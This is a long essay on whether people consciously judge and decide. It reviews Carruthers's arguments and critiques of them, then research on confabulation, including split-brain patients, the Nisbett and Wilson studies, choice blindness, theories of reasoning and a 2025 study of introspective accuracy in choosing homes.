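Carruthers thinks that consciousness can contain concepts as well as shapes and noises. One of his examples, in *The sensory-based theory of conscious thinking*, is imagining a palm tree on a golden beach. The brain binds the concepts "palm tree" and "beach" into the image and broadcasts them along with it. He admits that nobody yet knows how this binding works.

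But if a concept can become conscious by accompanying an image, perhaps a judgement can too. A review of Carruthers's book *The Centered Mind* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews similarly argues that a judgement may need activity in sensory areas to become conscious without consisting of that activity. In the same way, a passenger may need a train to get to London without being part of the train. Carruthers's evidence suggests at most that judgements need sensory activity to become conscious, whereas his conclusion requires that they cannot become conscious even with it. The reviewer also points out that the experiments behind the third premise all studied attention to sights and sounds. They may not show how attention to an abstract thought would work.

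Carruthers replies that a judgement is more than its content. Ruth can judge that the flat is affordable, hope that it is, or wonder whether it is. The content is the same each time, but the effect on what she does next differs. If she judges that the flat is affordable, she will stop checking her bank balance. On his account, the brain can broadcast "the flat is affordable" together with an image, but the broadcast content lacks the effects that make a state a judgement. According to Carruthers, people experience themselves as judging or deciding when the brain binds abstract concepts into an image, while the real judgements and decisions operate unconsciously.

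The argument therefore depends less on the brain's sensory areas than it first seems to. Even if all his premises about attention are correct, he still has to show that no conscious event has the effects of a judgement or decision.

### "I'll take the flat"

Suppose Ruth says silently to herself, "I'll take the flat." Carruthers agrees that she is conscious of these words. Her brain prepares to say them, holds back the instructions to her mouth and predicts how they would sound. When she attends to the predicted sound, she hears herself say the sentence in her mind.

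But Ruth might be saying the same words to practise what to say to the letting agent, or to see how the idea feels. Even if she means them, he denies that they are her decision. In a passage that Shepherd quotes, he says that a real decision has to be "the last deliberative mental event in the causal chain" leading to the action. On his account, Ruth's brain still has to interpret her words as a decision, which leads her to believe that she has decided. That belief and her existing general desire to do what she has decided to do then lead, unconsciously, to an intention to ring the agent. Her silent sentence helped to bring about the decision, but the decision came later and she was not conscious of it.

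An earlier unconscious decision also produced the sentence, since something had to select those words. Carruthers thinks this is true of everything in the stream of consciousness. In his view, even an idea that seems to come from nowhere results from an unconscious decision to shift attention or rehearse some words. He subtitled the last chapter of his book "The conscious mind as marionette". The Notre Dame reviewer doubts that having a thought counts as something a person actively does just because unconscious decisions of this kind produced it.

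The philosopher Keith Frankish disagrees about Ruth's silent sentence. As a dual-process theorist, he distinguishes fast, automatic, unconscious thinking (System 1) from slow, effortful, conscious thinking (System 2). He thinks the sentence can be a real decision if it ends her conscious reasoning about the flat. He accepts that it has its effects through unconscious beliefs and desires, but thinks they are part of the conscious decision and do not replace it.

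A committee works in much the same way. When a village hall committee votes to buy a piano, nothing happens until the treasurer writes a cheque, which depends on the treasurer believing that the vote took place and wanting to respect it. The treasurer also has to decide to write the cheque, but the committee still decided to buy the piano. By Carruthers's test, the vote would not count as a decision, because it is not the last piece of deliberation before the cheque. This suggests that his test is too strict, at least for decisions that take effect in several steps. He could reply that minds differ from committees, and that ordinary people believe their decisions lead directly to action.

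The psychologist Jonathan Evans, a dual-process theorist, sides with Carruthers rather than Frankish in *Introspection, confabulation, and dual-process theory* (2009). He holds that System 2 is conscious only in an illusory sense.

Shepherd questions whether the extra steps happen. An intention already moves a person to act, so she does not need a further desire to do what she intends. And the part of the mind that makes decisions should not need a signal from another part that it has made one. Suppose a woman at work goes over the reasons for leaving early, says to herself "I'm leaving" and stands up. It seems simpler to say that she consciously agreed to the plan and then carried it out.

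This reply works better for leaving the office than for Ruth's flat. Shepherd notes that Frankish's own account of decisions about what to do later includes a belief and a desire of this kind, which help people stick to a plan. Ruth cannot ring the agent until Friday morning, so overnight she has to remember that she has decided and care enough about the decision not to start deliberating again. Carruthers's extra steps are therefore plausible for the sort of considered choice that people think of as the clearest case of conscious deciding.

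Shepherd also argues that people might decide consciously even if Carruthers is right about the mechanism. Suppose someone on a couch consciously agrees to get up in five seconds, and this makes it 90% likely that unconscious processes will form the intention to get up. The conscious agreement does not complete the decision, but Shepherd thinks it still controls the process, and that we could reasonably call the whole sequence a conscious decision. To do so, we would have to give up the idea that a person must be conscious of forming the intention itself.

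Making an action 90% likely cannot be the whole reason to call something a decision, because an alarm clock may also make it 90% likely that someone gets up, and nobody calls the alarm a decision. Shepherd's better point is that the person consciously settles what to do and when, and unconscious processes then carry out that plan. This seems a sensible use of the word "decide". On this use, decisions could still be conscious, although consciousness would have a smaller role than in the everyday picture.

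### Knowing without interpreting

Carruthers's other argument starts from higher-order theories of consciousness, which the philosopher David Rosenthal and others have defended. On these theories, a mental state is conscious only if the person is aware of being in it without having to infer that she is. Suppose a friend points out that Ruth keeps finding reasons to cycle past the hill, and Ruth concludes that she must want the flat there. She now knows about her desire, but only by inference, as her friend does, and a higher-order theorist would not call the desire conscious on that basis.

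*Knowledge of our own thoughts is just as interpretive* (Carruthers, 2011) argues that people always learn about their own judgements and decisions by inference, though they rarely notice it. According to Carruthers's interpretive sensory-access theory, people use a single mind-reading faculty to work out their own thoughts and other people's. Ruth knows her own mind better than her friend knows it because she has more evidence, including her inner speech and mental images, but she does not have a different kind of access. If she has to interpret herself to know what she has decided, the decision is not conscious on a higher-order theory.

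Carruthers relies heavily on experiments in which people give false accounts of their own minds. In one kind, students who oppose higher tuition fees write an essay in favour of them. Those who believe they freely chose to write it later say they oppose the rise less, or even support it. Those who believe they had little choice do not change their answers. If the experimenters first ask how important the issue is, the students who felt free call it unimportant and then report the same opposition as before. He thinks the students feel bad about what they wrote and pick whichever answer makes them feel better. If they were directly aware of their real opinion at that moment, they would know they were lying, which ought to make them feel worse.

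This is good evidence that people can misreport a current opinion without noticing, but it doesn't show that they always have to interpret themselves. They might know some of their thoughts directly and guess at others. Carruthers replies that anyone who says this has to explain when each happens, and that nobody has managed to. Shepherd mentions one clue, from the philosophers Brian Fiala and Shaun Nichols. People who invent explanations in experiments often begin with "I don't know" and seem to have little confidence in what they say, whereas people are usually confident about what they are thinking. Inventing an explanation and reporting a thought may therefore involve different mechanisms.

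Carruthers also argues that if people had a separate way of knowing their own minds, brain disorders should sometimes damage it and leave mind-reading intact, or the other way round. He sees no such cases, and says that autistic people and people with schizophrenia tend to have difficulty with both. But two separate abilities can fail together. Someone with a poor grasp of what a belief is would struggle to describe her own beliefs and other people's, even if she learned about them in different ways.

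Decisions raise a further problem, because most of the experiments are about people's reasons rather than whether they were conscious of deciding. Shepherd gives the example of Dan, who has one ice cream sandwich and two children. He pictures his daughter's delight, gives her the sandwich, and later says that she deserved it more. He may be wrong about that and may not notice that he favours her, but he can still have been conscious of deciding to give it to her.

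Carruthers cites a 1992 experiment that deals with decisions more directly. People heard a click and chose whether to move their left or right index finger, while a magnetic pulse stimulated one side of the brain's motor area. When they moved within 200 milliseconds, they used the finger on the opposite side from the pulse 80% of the time, and were not aware of any influence. He concludes that the pulse moved the finger and that people wrongly believed they had decided to move it. Shepherd points out that slower responses showed no such effect, and that the experimenters do not say what people reported about their decisions. The pulse may have swayed people who were already close to choosing that finger. A later study makes this more plausible, because it found that people's arm reflexes grew stronger as they came closer to a decision. Even if the pulse influenced people's decisions, that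 does not show they were unconscious of making them.

The premise about self-knowledge also doesn't establish the conclusion about consciousness. Peters argues in *Self-Knowledge and Consciousness of Attitudes* that even if people know their judgements and decisions only through interpretation, neither higher-order theories nor global workspace theory implies that these are never conscious. This is clearest in workspace theory, because a content can be broadcast whether or not the person has any view about what kind of mental state she is in. So the evidence about self-interpretation carries much weight only for people who already think that consciousness requires a special kind of self-knowledge.

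### Why thoughts seem directly known

If people interpret themselves all the time, Carruthers argues, it does not feel that way because the mind-reading faculty treats minds as transparent to themselves. The faculty uses two rules: if a person thinks she is in some mental state, then she is in it, and if she thinks she is not in it, then she is not.

These rules save people effort when they deal with one another. If a colleague says "I want to help you", the listener has to work out whether he is sincere or joking. Her task would be much harder if she also had to ask whether he had misread his own wishes. It is quicker to assume that he knows what he wants, which is usually true.

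People then apply the same rules to themselves. When someone else's remark is ambiguous or a lot depends on it, the listener slows down, considers other meanings and notices that she is interpreting. But when Ruth hears herself say "I'll take the flat", her mind-reading faculty accepts the first meaning it finds, and it has no rule for checking whether she has misunderstood herself. Carruthers describes rare exceptions, such as feeling irritated and then realising that one is only hungry.

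A simpler explanation is that people believe they know their own thoughts directly because they do. Carruthers answers that everyday experience shows only that people are generally right about what they think, just as they are generally right about what they see, and that this cannot explain why mistakes about one's own thoughts seem impossible. This is a fair point against philosophers who held that such knowledge is infallible. But someone can believe in direct access without believing in infallibility, as most of his opponents now do.

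A philosopher who responded to the 2011 essay raised a further difficulty. When Ruth silently says "the rent is too high", she can infer that she believes this only if she usually believes what she says to herself. To check that, she seems to need some other way of knowing her beliefs. Carruthers could say that she checks as she does with other people, by seeing whether her actions fit what she says. That would justify her trust in her inner speech, but it does not seem to be how anyone comes to trust it.

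### Thought without words or pictures

Bühler's problem returned when the psychologist Russell Hurlburt found a different way of collecting reports. He gives people a beeper that sounds at random moments during the day. They note what they were experiencing just before the beep, and he later interviews them about it in detail. *A Theoretical Computer Science Perspective on Consciousness* (2020), also by the Blums, lists the five kinds of experience that Hurlburt and Christopher Heavey distinguish: inner speech, images, sensations, feelings and wordless thought, which Hurlburt calls unsymbolised thinking. One woman, for example, was wondering whether a friend would pick her up in his car or his truck, and reported no words or images of either. In a 2008 study of 30 students, Heavey and Hurlburt found such thoughts in about a fifth of the samples.

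If these reports are accurate, step 4 of Carruthers's argument is false. He can reply that the woman interpreted herself too quickly to notice, perhaps from a faint image and her knowledge that she needed a lift. Random beeps make it harder for people to prepare a theory about their own minds, but cannot rule out such quick self-interpretation. The reports also don't settle which mental state she was in. She was wondering about something, and had not yet judged or decided anything.

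Some philosophers, including Galen Strawson and David Pitt, argue that thinking has an experience of its own, apart from any words or images. Strawson imagines two people listening to the news in French, only one of whom speaks the language. They hear the same sounds, yet their experiences seem very different. Carruthers can accept this difference, because the French speaker's brain binds meanings into the sounds and broadcasts them together. Understanding a news report is also different from judging that it is true, so Strawson's example does not show that people are conscious of judgements, even if it shows that they are conscious of meanings.

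People who cannot form mental images are a harder test. The neurologist Adam Zeman named this condition aphantasia in 2015. A reader with aphantasia wrote to Carruthers that he could think of the dragon Smaug, then of the dragon Puff, and notice a clear difference without picturing either. Carruthers replied that he did not trust introspection in general. He guessed that the reader had some minimal dragon-like image, too vague to seem worth mentioning, and that the concept of Smaug was bound into it. He also confirmed that his theory rules out broadcasting a concept by itself.

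A brain-scanning study by Shuai Chang, Joel Pearson and colleagues (2025) gives this guess some support. When people with aphantasia tried to imagine a pattern, the researchers could tell which pattern it was from activity in the primary visual cortex, as accurately as they could for people with ordinary imagery. So the brains of people with aphantasia held some representation of the pattern, although they experienced no picture. But the activity resembled that of actually seeing the pattern only in the people with ordinary imagery. The result is also awkward for Carruthers, because on his theory people with aphantasia should have experienced an image if attention had strengthened a sensory representation and the brain had broadcast it. He could say that the representation was too weak or too altered for that, but it would then be hard to say what brain activity would count against his theory.

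Other people report little or no inner speech. Johanne Nedergaard and Gary Lupyan (2024) called this anendophasia, and compared 46 adults who reported little inner speech with 47 who reported a lot. Those with little inner speech were worse at remembering lists of words and judging whether the names of two pictured objects rhymed. But they were just as good at switching between tasks, although psychologists had thought people do this partly by talking to themselves.

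These people plainly make judgements and decisions, so not everyone's judging and deciding can consist of inner speech. Frankish could still be right if other conscious events, such as images or words spoken aloud, can play the same role. The finding doesn't count against Carruthers, who thinks the decisions were unconscious anyway. However, the experiment measured inner speech with questionnaires, and none of its tasks resembled choosing a flat. It would be more informative to find out how people with neither inner speech nor imagery make a long, difficult decision, and what they are conscious of when they do.

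### Responsibility for unconscious decisions

Many philosophers think that people act freely only if they can decide consciously. If they are right, Carruthers's claim might mean that no one is morally responsible for anything. In 2011 he wrote that there was no such thing as conscious agency and that the consequences for moral responsibility needed urgent attention. He later told Ayan that people can still have free will, because being free means acting on one's own reasons, "whether these are conscious or not". He added that conscious reflection does affect behaviour, though it works together with unconscious processes.

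King and Carruthers (2022) develop this position in *Responsibility and Consciousness*. They argue against the philosopher Neil Levy, who holds that people are responsible for an action only if they are conscious of what makes it right or wrong. Drawing on workspace theory, Levy argues that only broadcast information can be compared with everything else a person believes and values, so only conscious actions fully express who that person is.

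King and Carruthers test this on a woman who forgets her wedding anniversary. She may have seen the date while making plans with friends, and seeing it may have activated her memory of the anniversary. If so, the memory competed with the plans for her attention and lost. They argue that this competition depends partly on what she cares about. If the anniversary had mattered more to her, she would probably have remembered it, so her husband can reasonably blame her. They accept that blaming her would be less fair if she was exhausted or had urgent work. Their argument also depends on whether a memory was activated but lost the competition or was never activated, and we can rarely find out which happened.

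Sleepwalking looks like a better case for Levy. In 1987 a Canadian man, Kenneth Parks, drove 23 kilometres after falling asleep, assaulted his father-in-law and repeatedly stabbed his mother-in-law. A jury acquitted him. King and Carruthers agree with the verdict, but think his lack of consciousness was not the reason he was innocent. During sleepwalking, most of the brain areas that people use to evaluate and decide are inactive. What Parks did therefore reflected none of his values, unlike ordinary unconscious decisions, which do reflect a person's values.

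King and Carruthers still give consciousness a role, because reflection brings more of a person's values to bear. Someone who carefully works out the most hurtful thing to say is more to blame than someone who snaps the same words after a hard day. An interviewer who hurriedly rejects a black candidate because he "doesn't feel right" is to blame, but one who thinks it over and rejects him for being black is more to blame. They suggest that the law should reconsider the line between recklessness, where a person knows of a risk and ignores it, and negligence, where she is unaware of it. If she unconsciously registered the risk and dismissed it as unimportant, her guilt may fall between the two.

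Levy had answered an earlier version of their argument in *A Role for Consciousness After All* (2012), saying that the evidence against conscious judgements and decisions favours neither side in the debate about responsibility. He seems to be right. His condition requires a person to be conscious of certain facts, such as the risk to someone else, and Carruthers agrees that people can be conscious of such facts through words and images. Whether they are also conscious of the judgement they then make is a separate question.

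In Shepherd's experiments, people attributed more free will to someone whose conscious processes produced an act. King and Carruthers reply that even if most people thought consciousness was necessary for responsibility, it might matter only because it usually accompanies something else, such as control. Whether people can decide consciously matters more to Shepherd, because he thinks a mind that cannot may only witness its own activity. He does not claim to have proved that people ever decide consciously. But if consciously agreeing to a plan reliably leads people to carry it out, they can control what they do by consciously choosing which plans to agree to, even if the intention itself forms unconsciously a moment later.

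## Consciousness as an explainer of choices already made

On Shepherd's account, Ruth's conscious mind affects what she does, because agreeing to a plan makes her likely to carry it out. The explanation view holds that conscious thought usually comes too late to have even this effect. Unconscious processes choose the flat on the hill, and when Ruth feels she is weighing up the two flats, her mind is often building a case for a choice it has already made. She believes the case because a reason she found afterwards feels the same as one that influenced her choice.

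The weak form of this view holds that people sometimes invent the reasons they give for their choices without noticing. The strong form holds that people reason consciously because they have to justify themselves and persuade one another, and that any help this gives them in choosing is a side effect.

Neither form implies the other. Ruth might choose her flat by careful conscious reasoning, forget her real reason, and invent another a year later. A government spokeswoman who only defends other people's decisions may still describe their reasons accurately. Most of the experiments test only the weak form.

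### The shovel and the snow

In the 1970s the neuroscientist Michael Gazzaniga and his graduate student Joseph LeDoux tested a group of epilepsy patients. Surgeons had cut each patient's corpus callosum, the bundle of fibres between the two halves of the brain, to stop seizures from spreading. After this operation, a picture flashed to the left of the patient's gaze reaches only the right hemisphere, which mainly controls the left hand. A picture flashed to the right reaches only the left hemisphere, which mainly controls the right hand and, in most people, speech. According to *Michael Gazzaniga*, he first formulated his theory of the "interpreter" during this work.

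The best-known test involved a boy called P.S. His left hemisphere was shown a chicken's claw and his right hemisphere was shown a snowy scene, and he had to choose something to go with each. His right hand pointed to a chicken and his left hand to a shovel. *Split brain* reports that when he was asked about the shovel, he said it was for cleaning out the chicken coop. His left hemisphere, which produced the answer, had information about the claw and the shovel but none about the snow.

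Discover's *The last of the split brain patients* describes another case Gazzaniga likes to cite. One patient's right hemisphere received the word "smile" while the left received "face". Asked to draw what he had seen, he drew a smiling face. Gazzaniga asked why, and the patient replied by asking who would want a sad one. Gazzaniga concluded that the left hemisphere contains a system, the interpreter, that makes up a story to fit whatever the person has just done.

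P.S. gave a false reason and apparently believed it, so the weak form is true of him. But he lacked the real reason because surgeons had cut the route by which it would have reached his speech. If his brain had been undamaged, information about the snow would have got through, and he would probably have mentioned it. His answer is good evidence that people can fill a gap in what they know about themselves, but it doesn't show how often ordinary people have such gaps.

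It is also doubtful that the choice of the shovel was unconscious. LeDoux, Wilson and Gazzaniga (1977), in *A Divided Mind*, argued that P.S.'s right hemisphere had a consciousness of its own. It could not produce speech, but when they flashed part of a question to it, he could answer by arranging Scrabble letters, mostly with his left hand. He spelled his name, Paul, and his girlfriend's name, Liz. Asked what job he would pick, he spelled "automobile race", though aloud he said he would be a draughtsman. If LeDoux and colleagues were right, one conscious part of P.S. chose the shovel and another explained the choice.

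They also warned against treating him as typical. He had suffered severe seizures on the left side of his brain at about age two, and his right hemisphere had more language than that of any other split-brain patient they knew of.

### Four identical pairs of stockings

Nisbett and Wilson (1977) looked for invented reasons in people with undamaged brains. Their most famous study, described in a few lines of *Telling More Than We Can Know*, took place in a shop. In what they said was a consumer survey, they asked 52 passers-by which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, yet nobody gave its position as a reason. When the interviewers suggested that position might have affected people's choices, virtually everyone denied it, often with a worried look.

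An older experiment by the psychologist Norman Maier tested a harder kind of thinking. He hung two cords from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other, and asked people to tie the ends together. The most difficult solution was to attach a weight to one cord and swing it like a pendulum. When people were stuck, Maier walked past and casually set a cord moving. They then typically found the answer within 45 seconds, but fewer than a third mentioned the moving cord, even when he pressed them. Some people had earlier watched him twirl a weight on a cord, a hint that he had shown to be useless. All of them said that the twirling weight had helped and the moving cord had not.

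People also reported influences that did not exist. Nisbett and Wilson gave 152 students an extract from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Some versions left out a description of the baby's messy crib. The omission made no detectable difference to how moving the students found the extract, but 86% of those who had read the description said it made the extract more moving.

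Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their choices by judging what would be a plausible cause, not by looking back at what happened in their minds. A fine knit is a plausible reason to prefer a pair of stockings, whereas the pair's position on a table is not. They pointed out that people who had only read about some of these experiments made much the same mistakes as the participants. If the participants had a privileged view of their own minds, they should have done better than outsiders. On this account, people often give the correct reason because the real cause is often a plausible one, but they can only infer it, as an outsider would.

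In *Self-Knowledge*, a later review, Wilson and Dunn argue that people fail to know themselves more often because much of the mind is inaccessible than because they try to keep unwelcome thoughts out.

*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) points out a weakness in the stocking study, which is about the causes of a mental process and not the process itself. Nisbett and Wilson thought people might have carried over a shopping habit of holding off on what they see first and favouring what they see later. Suppose a woman handles the stockings from left to right, and this habit makes the last pair seem the sheerest. If she says she chose it for its sheerness, she is describing her reasoning correctly, but she does not know why the pair seemed sheer to her. Someone who believes the conscious mind does the choosing can easily accept that, since every chain of reasons starts from impressions that have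 their own causes.

We also can't infer much about any one shopper from a ratio of four to one. Even if position had no effect, about a quarter of people would have taken the right-hand pair, and they would have been correct to deny that position mattered to them. Nisbett and Wilson admitted that some participants may have named a more important cause than the one under study, and that the shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly. They had also picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong, but their own predictions about what would influence people were no more accurate than the participants' reports.

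Other psychologists objected to how Nisbett and Wilson questioned people. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued that people can accurately report what they are attending to if they think aloud while they work, but are much less reliable when asked afterwards why they did something. Nisbett and Wilson had nearly always asked afterwards. They conceded that their studies could not show that people would be wrong if interrupted in the middle of a choice and coached in what to look for. Hurlburt (1990), in *Sampling Normal and Schizophrenic Inner Experience*, treats the dispute as typical of how polarised the subject had become.

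### The face they did not choose

The psychologists Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues found a way to catch individuals giving false reasons for their choices. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (2005), 120 people looked at pairs of photographs of women's faces and pointed to the one they found more attractive. On some of the 15 rounds, the experimenter then handed them the chosen photograph and asked why they had picked it. On three rounds, he used a card trick to hand them the other photograph instead.

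Two people saw how the trick worked and were excluded. The other 118 noticed 46 of their 354 swaps at the time, or 13%. Even when they had unlimited time to choose and the two faces looked very different, they noticed no more than 27%. The experimenters later asked increasingly pointed questions, and let anyone who claimed to have noticed something pick out the photographs they suspected. Counting every kind of detection, including doubtful ones, people noticed at most 26% of all the swaps. Johansson and colleagues called this choice blindness. Of those who had noticed nothing, 84% believed they would notice such a trick.

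Some people explained their choice by citing a feature that only the wrong face had, such as dark hair when they had chosen a blonde. They could not have chosen the blonde for that reason, so this is clear evidence of the weak form. Others described the face they had really chosen, for example by praising a smile while holding a photograph of a solemn woman. Independent raters found that people explained the false choices with as much confidence, detail and emotion as the real ones.

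Johansson and colleagues raised the possibility that confabulation is normal and that truthful reports are what need explaining. Their comparison of reports is too weak to support this. A good forged banknote looks real, but that is no reason to think most banknotes are forged. Someone who remembers why she chose a face and someone who makes up a reason may well sound alike, particularly when each says only a sentence or two about a stranger's looks.

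The effect occurs with tastes and smells as well as faces. *Magic at the Marketplace* (Hall, 2010) reports an experiment in which people tasted jams or smelled teas, chose one, and were then secretly given the other to sample. They detected no more than a third of the swaps, and no more than half even when the pair was as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit jam.

All these figures are reliable only if people speak up when they notice something. Johansson told the British Psychological Society's Research Digest, in a report on The Psychologist's website, that interviews afterwards had confirmed the effect, and that people had not simply been afraid to say that something odd was going on. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (2025), which reports two experiments from the University of Tübingen, casts doubt on this. The researchers had 41 people choose between colour photographs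 on a screen. In eight of the 30 rounds, the computer then showed them the wrong photograph for five seconds before they explained their choice.

These people objected to 56% of the swaps. But when the researchers told them about the manipulation and asked which photographs had been wrong, they identified 84% of the swaps, including about five in six of the ones they had not objected to. Of the ten people who had never objected, nine said they had thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment, and eight said they had given reasons for choosing them anyway. Giving reasons in this way is playing along rather than confabulating, because people who confabulate believe what they say.

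The researchers also measured people's pupils, which widen when a person is surprised. The pupils widened at the wrong photographs even when people said nothing. This is weaker evidence than the memory test, because a pupil might react to a mismatch that the person is not conscious of.

The second experiment, with 23 people, used black-and-white faces, as Johansson and Hall had done. People could later identify only 29% of the swaps they had not objected to. They may have noticed others and forgotten them, since unfamiliar faces are hard to remember. Still, people had noticed most of the swaps they let pass with the colour photographs, and perhaps a minority of those with faces. The card trick may also fool people more thoroughly than a swap on a computer does. A wrong picture on a screen could be a software error or a slip of the finger, but people have good reason to think that a photograph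 they have just been handed is the one they picked.

How people treat that evidence depends partly on who provides it. *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness* (Marchant, Navarrete and colleagues, 2025) found in three experiments that people were more likely to report a swap when the experimenter seemed unreliable. They may have felt freer to complain or trusted their own memory more.

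The strength of people's preferences also matters. In both Tübingen experiments, people who were more confident of a choice were more likely to object when they saw the wrong picture. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* also cites a study in which children choosing between familiar brands of chocolate noticed about 85% of the swaps. *People confabulate with high confidence* suggests that people invent reasons mainly when they had little to base the decision on, which would explain why they can seem blind to their choices in one experiment and well informed about them in another.

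Ruth would certainly notice if the letting agent gave her the keys to the wrong flat, the one by the station. A mistake about her reasons is harder to notice, so she could get the flat she chose and still be wrong about why she wanted it.

### What giving reasons might be for

If people invent reasons so easily, they may have evolved to be good at it. The cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber developed this idea in *Why Do Humans Reason?* (2011) and *The Enigma of Reason* (2017). People depend on what others tell them, but others may be mistaken or lying, so listeners need to be careful about whom they believe. A careful listener, however, will also reject true and useful information from people she has no reason to trust. A speaker can overcome this distrust by giving an argument that the listener can check for herself. Mercier and Sperber conclude that reasoning evolved to persuade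 other people and to judge the arguments they offer.

If they are right, people should be biased and rather lazy when they produce arguments, and much more demanding when they assess someone else's. A person who wants to persuade has no use for arguments against her own view, and can start with a weak argument and improve it if the listener objects. In 2016 Mercier tested this with Emmanuel Trouche, Johansson and Hall, using a version of Johansson and Hall's trick. People solved reasoning problems, gave arguments for their answers, and then assessed what they took to be other people's arguments, one of which was their own. More than half of those who did not recognise it rejected it, and they were more likely to reject it when it was bad.

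The theory also predicts that people reason better in groups. One well-known puzzle shows four cards, marked E, K, 4 and 7, and asks which ones to turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. The answer is E and 7. In a 1998 study by David Moshman and Molly Geil, about one student in ten solved a puzzle of this type alone, but about three quarters of small groups solved it after discussion. Some groups succeeded although none of their members had started with the right answer, so having a member who already knew it can't fully explain the groups' success. Even in groups that had such a member, the others still had to recognise a good argument.

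This is the most developed version of the strong form, but it is more compatible with the thinker claim than it seems. Suppose Ruth prepares to defend choosing the flat on the hill to a friend, imagines the friend asking about the walk home in January, finds she has no answer and takes the other flat. She was reasoning to justify her choice, and the reasoning changed it. Mercier and Sperber's claim is about why the ability to reason evolved, and an ability can have uses other than the one that made it spread.

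Their theory is also more about reasons than consciousness. They think people find arguments mostly unconsciously and are aware only of the argument that results. The theory also explains little about conscious thinking in which nobody needs persuading, such as working out 17 times 24.

The psychologists Roy Baumeister and E. J. Masicampo proposed a broader social theory in *Conscious Thought Is for Facilitating Social and Cultural Interactions* (2010). In their view, conscious thought is a way of simulating events that are not happening now, such as a past quarrel, a future interview or how a plan will look to somebody else. Animals can respond to their surroundings without much of this. People also have to keep promises, follow rules, tell a consistent story about themselves and act on things they have only heard about. This requires them to put what they know into sentences and to turn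 other people's sentences into something they can act on. Baumeister and Masicampo think conscious thought influences behaviour mostly indirectly, through simulations that change what a person does later, rather than controlling it from moment to moment.

On this theory, Ruth's conscious mind does more than explain her choices. When she imagines the walk home in January, she reacts to it months in advance, and that reaction can affect what she chooses. This benefit doesn't depend on other people, since someone alone on an island would also do well to imagine the winter. Social life may explain why so much conscious thought is about what to say and what others will think, but it explains less convincingly why people think consciously at all.

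In both theories, invented reasons are useful because they influence other people. In *Rationalization Is Rational* (2020), the psychologist Fiery Cushman argues that they also help the person who invents them. He uses "rationalisation" to mean that a person acts for some cause other than reasoning, works out which beliefs and desires would have made the action sensible, and then adopts them.

Cushman points out that rationalisation can be useful, even though it looks like self-deception, because the causes of unreasoned action are often good guides. Instincts come from evolution, habits from years of reward and disappointment, and customs from the experience of many generations. The information in them can only produce actions until rationalisation turns it into beliefs and desires, which a person can use for planning.

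Suppose Ruth leans towards the hill because she has felt better in sunny rooms over the years, although she has never put this into words. When asked to explain, she says she needs morning light to work well. This is false as a report of her reasoning, because she didn't have this belief when she chose. But she has it now, and it may well be true. She can act on it by putting her desk by the east window and asking for a different office next year.

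Cushman's argument depends on the hidden cause of a choice being sensible. If a woman picks the right-hand stockings because of their position and then decides that she likes the knit, she has learned nothing true about stockings and may pay extra for the same knit next time. The argument does not require rationalisation to work every time, only often enough to be useful, but nobody has measured how often it works.

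Some evidence suggests that people adopt the beliefs they invent. In later choice-blindness experiments, people who had accepted the wrong face or political answer as their own tended to move towards it when they chose again. The Tübingen researchers think these people may have consciously changed their minds, or forgotten what they first chose. If Cushman is right, an explanation that comes too late to affect one choice can still affect the next, so conscious reasons have an influence that the explanation view seemed to rule out.

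### Reports that match the choices

For decades, most evidence about self-knowledge came from situations that experimenters had designed to mislead people. *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) studied a more ordinary kind of decision, very close to Ruth's. Its five studies, with 1,144 people in total, compared what people said about their choices with what could be inferred from the choices themselves.

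In the first two studies, people made 100 choices between imaginary homes to rent. A table described each pair by nine attributes, such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic, and people had to wait seven seconds before choosing. In the third, they chose between real films using attributes such as plot and dialogue, and knew they would have to watch the trailer of one they had picked. The researchers told people to pay attention to how they were choosing, but did not warn them they would have to describe it.

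The researchers then fitted mathematical models to the 100 choices to work out how each person had chosen. In the fullest model, each attribute has a weight, and a home's value is the sum of its scores, each multiplied by its attribute's weight. Suppose Ruth gives light a weight of 0.6, low rent 0.3 and a short journey 0.1. If the flat on the hill scores 1, 0.2 and 0.3 on these, its value is 0.6 + 0.06 + 0.03, or 0.69. If the flat by the station scores 0.1, 0.9 and 0.9, its value is 0.06 + 0.27 + 0.09, or 0.42, so she chooses the flat on the hill.

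People often use a shortcut instead. They may look at only one attribute, treat every attribute they care about as equally important, or note which home is better on each attribute without considering by how much. The method can change the result. If Ruth counted light, rent and journey equally, the station would score higher, by 1.9 to 1.5. Only 40% of participants used the full model. Morris and colleagues think earlier research underestimated people's self-knowledge partly because it assumed that everyone used the full model.

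After making their choices, people reported how much they had cared about each attribute and whether they had used each shortcut. The researchers then correlated each person's reported weights with the fitted ones, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. They also paid other people to study a chooser's 100 choices and guess the chooser's weights and method, with a bonus for accuracy.

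| Choices | Choosers' average correlation | Observers' average correlation | Choosers who identified the full method correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homes, same pairs for everyone | 0.80 | 0.63 | 35% |
| Homes, different pairs for each person | 0.86 | No observers | 36% |
| Films | 0.57 | 0.32 | 47% |

The choosers knew well how much weight they had given each attribute. Part of the success with homes came from people who had used a single attribute, since they only had to remember which one. But without them the average correlations were still 0.75 and 0.82 for homes and 0.52 for films. People were less good at describing how they had combined the attributes. Guessing would have been right about 17% of the time, and they were right two to three times as often, but more than half of them still got it wrong.

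The researchers described the first two studies to 147 decision scientists, who did not predict this result. Their average predicted correlation was 0.44, and the highest prediction, made by three of them, was 0.80. Senior professors were the least accurate, with an average prediction of 0.32. The experts' average prediction for the method was almost exactly right.

The comparison with observers matters most, because Nisbett and Wilson had relied on the same kind of test. They found that participants explained themselves no better than observers did, and concluded that people have no special access to their own minds. In this study, the observers had seen every choice and could earn money for accuracy, but they still did worse than the choosers. For homes, the choosers' reports accounted for twice as much of the variation in the fitted weights as the observers' guesses did, and for films,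 five times as much.

The choosers might have had some other advantage, such as memories of looking for a real flat or a general idea of themselves as people who hate small rooms. Morris and colleagues found little sign of this. People with more experience of choosing homes or films were no more accurate, and observers did no better when they resembled the chooser in traits such as age and background. Neither result rules out such an advantage, because a person can know a good deal about her own tastes that similar people wouldn't.

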